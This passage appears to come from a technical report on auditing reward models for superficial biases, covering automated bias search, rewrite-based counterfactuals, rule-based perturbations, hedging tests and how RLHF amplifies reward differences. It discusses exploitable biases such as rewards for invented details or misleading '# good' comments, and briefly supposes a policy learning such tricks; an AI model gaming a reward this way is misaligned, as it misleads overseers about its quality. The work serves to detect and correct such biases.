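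So far the auditor has had to name the attribute in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) show a language model responses with their rewards and have it propose attributes. They test each attribute with rewrites, keep the promising attributes, ask for variations on them, and repeat. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it.

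Wang and colleagues use a third design, between the single and the double rewrite. From one original, the rewriter makes a version with the attribute and a version without it. Both versions have been rewritten once, so any polish the rewriter adds cancels without a second pass. However, a rewriter asked to remove triple spaces from a text that has none may return it unchanged, which makes the comparison a single rewrite again. For the final tests, they used rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, reasoning that three different models are less likely to make the same off-target changes.

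The researchers searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 20 topics. Seventeen candidates reached the last stage, and 10 of them held up on new prompts. The oddest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. Before testing extra spacing, which raised the reward by 0.91, the search tested spelling mistakes, which lowered it by 0.40, and repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76. Adding plausible false details to answers about made-up events raised the reward by 2.52. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would favor answers with the invented details about 93% of the time, while the judge favored them in about 16% of comparisons.

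The results varied with the prompts. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, the reward model favored only one of seven kinds of formatting, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists, a preference that an audit on the broad mixture alone would have missed.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the attributes. The model takes a prompt and two responses, along with which one got the higher reward, and describes behaviors that could explain the difference, such as restating the user's situation before answering. Another language model then adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behavior raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Training on both passing and failing explanations teaches the explainer to produce more that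 pass.

For FsfairX, 48.4% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's and 21.1% of those from Jiang and colleagues' method. If edits moved rewards up or down at random, about 25% would pass.

He and colleagues compare each rewrite with the original and don't rewrite twice, but testing both the addition and the removal of a behavior gives some protection against the effect of polish. Suppose again that polish adds 0.3. If a behavior has no effect of its own, the reward rises by 0.3 whether the rewriter adds the behavior or removes it, so the behavior passes the first test but fails the second, which requires the reward to fall. However, this method misses small effects. A behavior worth 0.2 would also fail the second test, since removing it would change the reward by −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1.

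An explanation can pass both tests and still be wrong, as one of their examples shows. The question was why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response gave a muddled answer that suggested they might have wings. To make the response more direct, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also supplied a clear correct answer. A better indication of the effect of directness is the drop in reward from 7.1 to 5.8 when the rewriter removed directness from the other response, which stayed correct.

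He and colleagues then looked for biases by keeping only explanations from pairs in which the reward model had disagreed with a human. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B they arrived at six, including padding, prestigious wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They wrote such behaviors into rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answer. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. These are the accuracies on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks:

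| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs | Half ordinary, half targeted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The targeted pairs helped all three reward models, but ordinary training data alone produced at least 60% of each improvement. For the Skywork model, which was the most resistant at the start, knowing the biases added only 0.4 points.

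## Errors that the rewriting model introduces

A double rewrite removes an error only if the error changes the rewards of both versions by the same amount. For any single rewrite, Reber and colleagues define the error as the reward of the text that the rewriter produced minus the reward of a perfect counterfactual, which would differ from the original only in the attribute. When the attribute is length, the errors enter the result like this:

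double-rewrite estimate = true effect + average error of the long rewrites − average error of the short rewrites

If the rewriter's polish raises the reward of both versions by 0.3, subtracting one score from the other cancels it. A change remains in the estimate if the rewriter makes it only when lengthening, or if it affects the reward more in a long response. Auditors can't measure either error directly, because nobody has perfect pairs of responses that differ only in length. They have to consider which errors are likely to differ between the two versions and look for signs of them.

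### Which errors cancel

The table shows the good, short response from the worked example, which has a reward of 2.0, as a rewriter lengthens it and then shortens it again. The true effect of length is still 0.5.

| What the rewriter does | Reward after lengthening | Reward after shortening again | Double-rewrite estimate | Change over the round trip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes only the length | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
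| Also adds polish worth 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Adds polish, and a fact worth 0.2 that survives shortening | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Adds polish, and a fact worth 0.2 that shortening removes | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Adds polish worth 0.3 in a short response and 0.5 in a long one | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Adds another 0.3 of polish on every pass | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 | +0.6 |

With length, added facts are probably the biggest problem, because a language model needs new material to lengthen a response. When it then has to shorten the response, it will tend to cut the least essential material, which may include the sentences it has just added. The estimate is then 0.7. Some prompts explicitly ask for additions. For the verbose math solutions in *One Bias After Another*, the prompt told the rewriter to "add more explanation" and "include additional context".

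An estimate of 0.7 is reasonable for the total effect of lengthening with this rewriter, but wrong for the direct effect.

Facts added during the lengthening do no harm if they remain after the shortening, because both versions then contain them. This seems to have happened to an answer about aluminum foil in the samples from Reber and colleagues. The original stated that wrapping things in foil "will definitely" keep them from heating up in the sun. After GPT-4o lengthened the answer and shortened it again, it stated that foil "can" do this and included the added explanation that foil reflects sunlight. The change from "will definitely" to "can" shows that an instruction about length can also alter how confident an answer sounds.

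Rewriting a response to change one attribute can also change what the response claims. For example, a rewriter asked to make "this drug may help some patients" sound more confident might write "this drug helps patients", which could be false. If the reward model scores the new sentence lower, it may be responding to the inaccuracy, but the auditor would record a penalty for confidence.

GPT-4o also introduced an error when it rewrote a chatbot answer to change its sentiment. The answer listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for a student. To make it negative, GPT-4o wrote "unable to", and ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o made the answer positive again, the reward rose to 0.109. The double rewrite therefore gives a sentiment effect of 0.070 for this answer, although the negative version also contradicts the original.

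In the last row of the table, the rewriter improves the text on every pass, so the second rewrite is always more polished than the first. For a short original, the second rewrite is the short version, so the estimated effect of length (the ATU) falls to 0.2. For a long original, the second rewrite is the long version, so the estimate (the ATT) rises to 0.8. The rewriter alone can therefore produce a gap between the ATT and the ATU, even when the true effect of length is 0.5 for every text. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their search for biases by making both versions from the same original.

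### When polish is worth more in a long response

In the fifth row of the table, the rewriter makes the same kind of improvement in both directions, and the estimate is still too high. For example, paragraph breaks help the reader of a 400-word answer but make little difference in a 40-word one, so they might raise the reward model's score more for the long answer. This would violate the assumption, required for RATE's proof, that off-target changes add to the reward separately from length.

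Let P be 1 for a polished response and 0 for an unpolished one, and suppose the reward model follows the rule

reward = 2Q + 0.5W + 0.3P + 0.2PW

The effect of length is then 0.5 + 0.2P, which is 0.5 in unpolished text and 0.7 in polished text. The double rewrite compares two polished texts and returns 0.7. Rewriting has changed the audit distribution from unpolished to polished responses, so this estimate is correct for the rewritten responses but not for the ones the auditor started with.

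How much this matters depends on whose responses the auditor cares about. The 0.7 figure is wrong for posts that people wrote on an internet forum, but it is a better estimate than 0.5 for a policy that already writes polished answers. An auditor can limit the change by having one language model write both the originals and the rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Fein and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in their length experiment. The best model for this would often be the policy that the developer plans to train, provided it can follow the rewriting instructions.

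Rewriting can also change how much of the attribute a response has. The answer about stretching in the previous section went from about 70 words to 115 and then to 55, so the round trip did not restore its original length. Auditors should report the difference in words along with the difference in reward. Otherwise, a rewriter that tends to double the length of a response will make a reward model look more sensitive than a rewriter that adds a single sentence would.

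For attributes without a natural unit, the problem is harder to see. One chatbot answer in the data from Reber and colleagues described bouillabaisse as a great example of a seafood soup but was labeled as having negative sentiment. Rewriting it to be "positive" hardly changed its reward, from 0.100 to 0.102. Rewriting that version to be negative again made it call the soup "a disappointing example", and the reward dropped to 0.051. The double rewrite therefore gives an effect of 0.051 for this answer, almost entirely because of a negative tone that the original never had. To avoid such cases, Reber and colleagues use only data in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

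### Reward models that favor particular writing styles

A rewriter also replaces some of the original wording with its own. This may distort the measurement, because Fein and colleagues found signs that reward models' scores depend on which language model wrote the text.

They took 4,800 responses that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts. For each response, they measured how typical it was of a particular language model m, compared with nine other models:

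style score = s(m) − median of s over the other models, where s = log(probability of the response given the prompt) / (length in bytes)

Subtracting the median matters because every language model assigns a high probability to plain, predictable text. A positive score means that the response is more typical of m than of the others. Fein and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the reward. They repeated this for ten language models and five reward models. These are the results for four of the language models:

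| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.14 | −0.23 |

Most of the correlations were weak. For each reward model, the average absolute correlation across all ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12. The largest correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward ranks.

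Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as rewards and penalties for style, but the correlations come from existing responses pooled over many prompts, so differences in quality could also explain them. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may simply be better than text typical of an older model such as Llama-2-13B. Quality is less likely to explain why the reward models disagree about the same responses. DeBERTa's rewards were higher for responses typical of Llama-2-13B, while those of all three Skywork models were lower. DeBERTa measures quality poorly, though, so this disagreement is suggestive evidence at best.

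An estimate from a single rewrite includes any reward for the rewriter's style. A double rewrite removes this reward if both versions have the style to the same degree, which may depend on whether the original was long or short. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to text that is entirely in GPT-4o's words. GPT-4o might shorten a long human answer mainly by deleting sentences, so that half of the remaining wording is still the person's and the bonus is only 0.1. When it lengthens this version, it writes most of the new text itself, and the bonus approaches 0.2. The estimate for this answer is then about 0.1 too high. The error is smaller for a short human answer, because the lengthened version is already mostly GPT-4o's wording and remains so after shortening. Errors of this kind would therefore affect the ATT, which averages over long answers, more than the ATU, which averages over short ones.

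Rewriting errors could also distort comparisons between reward models. Two models with the same true sensitivity to length would get different estimates if one favored the rewriter's style and the other penalized it, and a different rewriter could reverse which model appears more sensitive. Using this style score to check whether reward models favor GPT-4o's writing requires access to the probabilities GPT-4o assigns to text. Fein and colleagues consider it plausible that reward models are also sensitive to the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because common training data include those models' responses.

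### Checking the rewrites

The cheapest check is the one that RATE already provides, comparing the rewards of the originals with those of the round-trip rewrites. A difference reveals off-target changes or a failure to restore the attribute, but its size is a poor guide to the error in the estimate. In the table above, a fact that survives shortening increases the round-trip change to 0.5 and causes no error, while a fact that shortening removes causes an error of 0.2 and leaves the round-trip change at 0.3. If a share k of the added content survives, then

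double-rewrite estimate = 0.5 + 0.2(1 − k)

round-trip change = 0.3 + 0.2k

The round trip's similarity to the original and the accuracy of the double-rewrite estimate can move in opposite directions. For the answer about the criminal justice degree, the round trip looked nearly perfect although the negative version had reversed the claim. In another example, a chatbot had asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". GPT-4o was supposed to make this question more positive but answered it instead, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The next rewrite kept the answer and scored 0.094. The round trip therefore differs visibly from the original, but because both rewrites contain the answer, comparing them removes most of the error and reduces the apparent effect of sentiment from 0.031 to 0.014.

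Round trips are more informative when split by direction. In the eight sample ELI5 answers with ArmoRM's scores, the rewards of all four short originals rose, by an average of 0.025, while those of the four long originals fell by an average of 0.009. If the rewriting had polished both groups equally, both averages would have risen. Perhaps shortening lost content that GPT-4o could not restore, or the short originals had more to correct. A full audit could settle this, but eight answers are too few.

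The auditor can also compare the long and short rewrites on other attributes, such as formatting, typos, hedging and the number of distinct facts, since only differences between the two rewrites bias the estimate. This would detect the problem in Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of lengthening, which adds facts and also replaces the statement that exercise "improves" cardiovascular health with one that people "may experience" better function. The check can't detect differences in attributes that no one has thought to measure.

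General measures of similarity don't require a list of attributes, but they are crude. In DynaCF, a training method that uses rule-based edits, Liu and colleagues keep an edited response only if its word overlap with the original is at least 55% for ordinary text, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics. Changing "able" to "unable" in a 20-word sentence leaves 95% of the words in place and would pass all three thresholds. They also require edits to mathematics and code to keep every number, but this doesn't prevent an edit from adding incorrect ones. They acknowledge that their edits may still alter useful information or leave part of the surface attribute in place.

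A placebo rewrite estimates how much rewriting changes the reward when the attribute stays the same. The auditor asks the rewriter for a new version with the same length and content, then compares its reward with the original's. In the worked example, the difference would be 0.3, which is the reward added by the polish. A placebo cannot detect changes that the rewriter makes only when lengthening or only when shortening. It can also underestimate the effect of the polish, because a language model given nothing in particular to change may return the text almost untouched.

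Using several rewriters, as Wang and colleagues did, helps detect errors from habits that differ between language models, such as writing style. If the length effect is 0.7 with GPT-4o's rewrites and 0.4 with another model's, at least one of the estimates includes an effect of something other than length. Agreement between rewriters is weaker evidence that the estimates are correct, because most language models probably add useful details when they have to write more, and so would share that error.

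Checking the content is the most direct way to find errors in it. For mathematics and code, an answer key or software tests can confirm that both versions are still correct. But two solutions can reach the same answer while one explains much more, and an answer key would miss this difference. For other responses, someone can list the claims in each version and mark those that appear in only one. This detects the fact worth 0.2 that the round trip and the placebo both miss. It takes more work, though, and a language model that does the checking may overlook small changes in meaning.

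Bharadwaj and colleagues also had people in the United States and Britain rate the pairs. Raters chose the better response or declared a tie, and gave a written reason. They chose the longer version much less often than the reward models did. If GPT-4o had been adding facts that readers valued, people should have liked the longer versions more. This makes it less likely that useful content explains the reward models' preference, although raters who spend a few minutes on a task may not notice or verify every fact. Raters' preferences also don't show whether the rewriter changed only the length. The auditor would have to ask about that separately, though raters could mention differences the auditor had not expected in their written reasons.

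According to Reber and colleagues, Fryer and colleagues (2022) scored rewrites on fluency, the presence of the intended attribute, and how well they preserved the label and meaning. Such scores can help identify a bad rewriter, but a high average similarity in meaning doesn't rule out a small difference that always favors the longer version. Reber and colleagues consider the quality of a rewrite subjective, since there is no true counterfactual to compare it with.

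Edits by people could serve as a partial standard for checking GPT-4o's rewrites. Abraham and colleagues (2022) measured how individual opinions in restaurant reviews affect a classifier, using reviews that people had rewritten. An auditor could similarly have people lengthen and shorten a few hundred responses, then compare the measured effect of length with the one from GPT-4o's rewrites. Human editors also change things other than length, but they are unlikely to make exactly the same changes as GPT-4o.

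### BiasReducer's artifact term

A researcher can train a model to detect the rewriter's side effects instead of canceling them by subtraction. Liu and colleagues do this in BiasReducer, a method for making an existing reward model less dependent on attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

The method applies to reward models whose last step is a weighted sum. Such a model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers h and then calculates

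reward = w · h + b

When a rewriter edits a response, h changes by δ = h(edited) − h(original), and the reward changes by w · δ. This difference combines the intended change with all the side effects. BiasReducer trains an encoder that maps such differences to new coordinates, each representing an attribute such as length or confidence. Another coordinate represents artifacts, the changes that different rewrites have in common.

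Training requires the length coordinate to go up when the rewriter lengthens a response and down when it shortens one. The artifact coordinate has to move in the same direction for every kind of rewrite, and by more than any other coordinate. Side effects such as polish should then end up in the artifact coordinate, which BiasReducer ignores when it edits the reward model. For verbosity and for emojis and exclamation marks, Liu and colleagues also subtract the change that a matched control rewrite produces, which works like a placebo.

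Comparing opposite edits can separate the effect of polish from the effect of length. In the worked example, polish added 0.3 to the reward, so lengthening changed the reward by 0.8 and shortening changed it by −0.2. Half the sum of these changes is 0.3, the effect of polish, and half their difference is 0.5, the effect of length. BiasReducer learns to separate the two effects from many examples instead of using this formula, but it also relies on comparing opposite edits.

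This method therefore has the same weakness as the double rewrite. If lengthening also adds a fact worth 0.2 and shortening removes one, the changes become 1.0 and −0.4. Half the sum is still 0.3, but half the difference rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The fact's value is counted as part of the effect of length because the fact appears and disappears with the extra words.

Liu and colleagues also check whether lengthening and shortening responses move the length coordinate by similar amounts in opposite directions. This could reveal a rewriter that adds facts when lengthening but removes only padding when shortening. It would miss one that adds and removes equally valuable facts. In another check, they compare the change in h from rewriting with the change that accompanies greater length in ordinary pairs of responses. Agreement between the two changes is hard to interpret, because the longer response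 in an ordinary pair usually contains more information too.

Training BiasReducer without the artifact term reduced the average accuracy it added to five reward models. The gain fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points on the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench, from 18.0 to 15.3 on Arena-StyleConflict, and from 6.9 to 6.1 on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of several superficial biases.

The version with the artifact term did better in only 9 of the 15 combinations of reward model and benchmark, and for one reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, it did worse on all three benchmarks. Removing the term also barely changed how well the coordinates tracked their intended attributes. This suggests that the artifact term is somewhat useful for correcting reward models, but it is weak evidence that the term isolates the side effects of rewriting. The accuracy gains depend on many other parts of the method, and Arena-StyleConflict,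 where the average gain was largest, favors any correction that penalizes length.

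## Controlled perturbations

In a controlled perturbation, the auditor edits every response with the same fixed rule, usually a few lines of code. The rule might put bold marks around a phrase, add an exclamation mark or an emoji, insert blank lines, append a filler sentence, put a hedging phrase in front of the answer, or introduce typos. A language model asked to rewrite a response can make unwanted changes because it has to decide how to carry out the instruction. A fixed rule leaves the rest of the response identical, which a simple text comparison can confirm. Neither the prompt nor the quality of the original can confound the result, because the auditor compares each response with an edited copy of itself.

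However, the edited text may be unlike anything a policy would write. A fixed edit also changes the attribute in only one way. For example, padding is only one way to make a response longer.

### Paired differences

For each response, the auditor subtracts the original's reward from the edited version's and averages the differences:

dᵢ = r(xᵢ, edited yᵢ) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ)

effect = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

95% confidence interval = effect ± 1.96 · s/√n

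Here s is the standard deviation of the differences. If adding bold marks to 100 responses raises the reward by 0.30 on average and s is 0.80, the standard error is 0.08 and the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.46. When several responses answer the same prompt, the auditor should average their differences and count the prompt once, because the differences may be correlated.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a permutation test, which doesn't require the differences to follow a particular distribution. If an edit has no effect, a difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random B times and counts the number of rounds, c, in which the test statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The researchers tried ten kinds of change on each of 26 reward models. Ten independent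 tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive even if nothing has an effect, so the researchers also correct for the number of tests.

Their differences are changes in the Bradley-Terry probability that the better of two responses wins, and they test only for decreases. This suits a reliability check, but an auditor measuring sensitivity should test for changes in both directions. On chat prompts, detailed Markdown formatting raised the probability that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave the better response by 0.49 standard deviations of the differences, a sizable increase that a test for decreases can't detect.

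Rounding can hide the effect of a very small edit. In an example from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, FsfairX scored a well-formatted wrong answer at −3.0312 and a plain correct one at −3.0468. For numbers of this size, the gap of 0.0156 is exactly one step in bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in language models. Adding one exclamation mark may therefore appear to change the score by a whole step or not at all, so it is safer to calculate the scores in higher precision.

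### Varying the dose

By applying the same rule at several strengths, an auditor can draw a dose-response curve:

effect(k) = average of r(x, y with k bold phrases) − r(x, y)

A perturbation test should vary the amount of the attribute across the range found in real responses, which an auditor can find by counting asterisks, exclamation marks or blank lines. Suppose one bold phrase adds 0.3 to the reward, three add 0.5, and thirty subtract 0.2. An auditor who tried only thirty would conclude that the reward model penalizes bold text, although it rewards the amounts that a policy is most likely to use.

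The relationship between length and reward may follow a similar curve. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that it flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, but this may not hold for text that an auditor adds.

Confidence can't be counted directly, but a rule can still vary it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment with identical responses that differed only in whether a high or a low confidence score was appended. Reward models consistently favored the copy with the high score, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead, because some reward models favored particular numbers. Ideally, "high" would earn the most reward only on correct answers. The rank correlation between a reward model's favored confidence level and the answer's correctness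 was 0.35 for the best of five reward models and about zero for DeBERTa.

### Removing formatting from real answers

An auditor can also start with responses that have the attribute and remove it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers from seven language models to prompts from Chatbot Arena. They made 200 pairs per pattern by selecting answers with that pattern, such as bold text, and removing it. The table shows how often each model favored the version with the pattern, counting ties as half. OffsetBias is the reward model that NCSOFT developed from FsfairX to reduce its biases. GPT-4 Turbo acted as a judge.

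| Pattern | ArmoRM | FsfairX | OffsetBias | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bold text | 98.0% | 95.5% | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 50.5% | 68.5% | 84.0% | 75.8% |
| Emojis | 55.0% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 34.5% | 28.5% | 38.0% | 80.5% |
| Links | 27.0% | 64.5% | 62.0% | 87.3% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure") | 28.5% | 59.5% | 30.5% | 88.8% |

With 200 pairs, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so ArmoRM may have no preference for lists or emojis. Its preference for bold text is clearly outside that margin. NCSOFT's training, which did not target formatting, reduced the preference for bold text but increased the preference for lists. The percentages show how often a model prefers each pattern, but not how much reward the pattern adds.

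Every original had the pattern, so the results correspond to the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). Adding bold marks to answers that had none could have a different effect. An advantage of this design is that every pair includes a response that a language model actually wrote.

Removing asterisks is mechanical, but turning a list into prose requires decisions about punctuation and linking words. Adding formatting can also change the content by accident. To illustrate how formatting can change GPT-4's verdict, Zhang and colleagues print an answer before and after adding bold text and a numbered list. The formatted version is missing a sentence, which a comparison of the two texts would have caught.

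The researchers also planted a bias in a reward model's training data to check that their test would detect it. They first removed all training examples with bold text, then added pairs in which the preferred response had bold text. The win rate for bold text was 57.5% with no such pairs, 66% with 0.35% added, and 88% with 0.70% added.

### Edits to both responses

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to RewardBench and tested ten reward models. Some transformations follow simple rules, while others, such as paraphrasing, use a language model. Many change the prompt and both responses. The researchers then measured how often the reward model still ranked the better response first. These are the accuracies before and after six rule-based edits for three of the reward models:

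| Edit | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 79% → 77% |
| Filler such as "and true is true" | 92% → 85% | 89% → 87% | 85% → 79% |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 83% → 66% |
| Swapped formats for the final answer in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% |
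| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 80% → 60% |
| "# bad" after correct lines, "# good" after wrong ones | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% |

These accuracies don't measure the effect of an edit on the reward. If filler lowers both rewards by 3, the ranking stays the same, and so does the accuracy. Wu and colleagues chose this measure because an edit could justify a lower reward. For example, quotation marks around a whole response are arguably bad style, but when both responses have them, the ranking should not change. They found that some edits changed the rewards drastically while accuracy hardly fell. An auditor can estimate sensitivity from the same edited texts by calculating dᵢ for each response.

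The last two rows show that the effect of an edit depends heavily on whether both responses get the same one. Comments don't change what a program does. Adding "# bad" to both programs made no difference to the Skywork-Llama model's accuracy, but when the correct program had "# bad" and the wrong one had "# good", the model ranked the wrong program higher in most pairs.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, format is confounded with correctness, because correct solutions always have the final answer in a box and incorrect ones have it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered both Skywork models' accuracy by about 20 points, so part of their original accuracy probably came from recognizing the format. InternLM2's accuracy didn't fall.

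Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the average loss of accuracy across all the edits fell from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but part of the smaller loss came from accuracy on the unedited questions dropping from 70.6% to 66.4%.

Some benchmarks change only the wrong answer. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces PreferenceHack, in which GPT-4o-mini makes the wrong answer longer, turns it into a list or gives it a positive tone. The benchmark's score, like Hard accuracy on RM-Bench, also depends on how well the reward model detects errors, so an auditor should score the unedited wrong answer too.

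### Hedging a correct answer

An edit can follow a fixed rule and still change quality. Typos make a response harder to read, so a slightly lower reward is reasonable. A hedge makes a correct answer less useful but warns the reader about a wrong one. If it lowers a correct answer's value by 1 and raises a wrong answer's value by 2, adding it increases the expected value whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds.

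Fein and colleagues tested this by replacing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U the expression of uncertainty. They expect a reward model that is capable of the task to satisfy

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

Hedging should not raise the reward for a correct answer or lower it for an incorrect one. Averaging over both kinds of answer would mix two effects whose desired signs are opposite.

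They tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. When the correct answer had the hedge and the incorrect one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In this table, the last two columns are averages over the four datasets:

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Hedged correct beats direct incorrect | Hedged incorrect beats direct incorrect |
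|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46% | 5% |

Three of the five reward models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. Adding the hedge lowered DeBERTa's accuracy the least, but only because its accuracy without the hedge was already near chance, at about 50%.

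The last column is stronger evidence of bias, because a hedge on a wrong answer should raise the reward if it has any effect. The reward models usually gave the hedged version a lower reward. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where the hedged version scored higher 62.6% of the time.

A reward model might penalize hedging on a wrong answer because it incorrectly rates the answer as correct. Another test by Fein and colleagues makes this an unlikely explanation for most of the penalty. They looked at questions where a reward model had scored the correct answer below an incorrect one. If the model rates the correct answer as wrong, it should score the hedged version of that answer higher than the direct version. But Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version higher in 87% to 100% of these cases, depending on the dataset.

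The test uses only one hedge, which is in the first person and adds seven words. A phrase such as "probably" or "the evidence suggests" might lower the score much less. The short, uniform answers are also unlike most chatbot responses, where a hedge usually applies to one claim among many.

### Filler and natural length

Adding filler can lower the reward even if the reward model favors naturally long answers, because those answers usually contain more information, which filler doesn't add. A filler test therefore measures something closer to the direct effect of length than to its total effect, but the result also includes any penalty for irrelevant text. An auditor who tried only filler could wrongly conclude that the reward model penalizes long answers in general.

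Real reward models may well behave like this. Annotators tended to choose long answers that contained more information, and they had little reason to choose nonsense. A reward model can learn to reward length in the kind of text it was trained on without rewarding it in other kinds of text.

The filler's position could matter too. Reward models usually calculate the score from their internal state at the last token, so a strange phrase may affect the score more at the end of a response than in the middle. Testing several positions would show whether position affects the score.

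A filler test is more informative when the filler raises the reward than when it lowers it. Meaningless filler adds no information, so a higher reward is strong evidence that the model rewards length itself. If filler lowers the reward, the model may still reward an answer for making the same point twice in fluent prose, and a policy is more likely to gain length that way than by adding meaningless filler.

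### Making edits more realistic

An auditor can check whether an edit is realistic by calculating how probable the edited text is under the reference policy. If it is far less probable than the policy's ordinary responses, the measured effect may be poor evidence of how the attribute affects the reward for those responses. The policy's own output is a better source of edits. An auditor can write rules that add or remove its usual opening phrases, hedges and closing offers of help.

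Unrealistic edits can still be useful for finding weaknesses in a reward model. Few programmers write "# good" after every line, but a policy could learn to do so if that raised the reward.

Using several versions of an edit also lets the confidence interval account for differences between versions. Suppose five hedging phrases change the reward by −2.0, −1.2, −0.9, −0.4 and +0.1. With thousands of responses, the auditor could estimate each effect very precisely. But if the five phrases are a random sample of possible hedges, the estimated average effect of hedging is −0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.9 to +0.1. More responses would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of phrase.

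## How optimization turns a reward difference into a change in behavior

The methods described so far measure how a reward model scores particular responses. Developers also need to know how much longer a policy's answers will become when they optimize it against that reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for such changes. They apply it to sycophancy towards users with false beliefs, but it works for any attribute. When optimization is weak,

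change in the attribute's frequency ≈ Cov(attribute, reward) / β

The covariance is computed over the reference policy's responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of what this report calls β, so they multiply the covariance by β instead of dividing by it.

### Where the formula comes from

The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and divides by Z, the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. With W = 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, the new share of long responses is E[W · e^(r/β)] / Z, where E is also an average over the reference policy's responses. Subtracting the original share, E[W], gives

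change = (E[W · e^(r/β)] − E[W] · E[e^(r/β)]) / Z = Cov(W, e^(r/β)) / Z

This formula is exact for every β, and it simplifies when the rewards for a prompt differ by much less than β. Only differences in reward matter, so shifting the rewards to average zero changes nothing. After the shift, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and Z is close to 1. The constant 1 has zero covariance with W, so the formula reduces to approximately Cov(W, r)/β.

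For an attribute that a response either has or lacks, with p as its share of the reference policy's responses,

Cov(W, r) = p(1 − p) · (average reward with the attribute − average reward without it)

The part in brackets is the association, measured within a prompt. In the worked example, now treated as one policy's answers to one prompt, half the answers are long and the association is 1.7, so the covariance is 0.25 × 1.7 = 0.425. At β = 10, the formula gives a rise in the share of long answers from 0.500 to 0.5425, and the exact result is 0.5423.

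### Base rates

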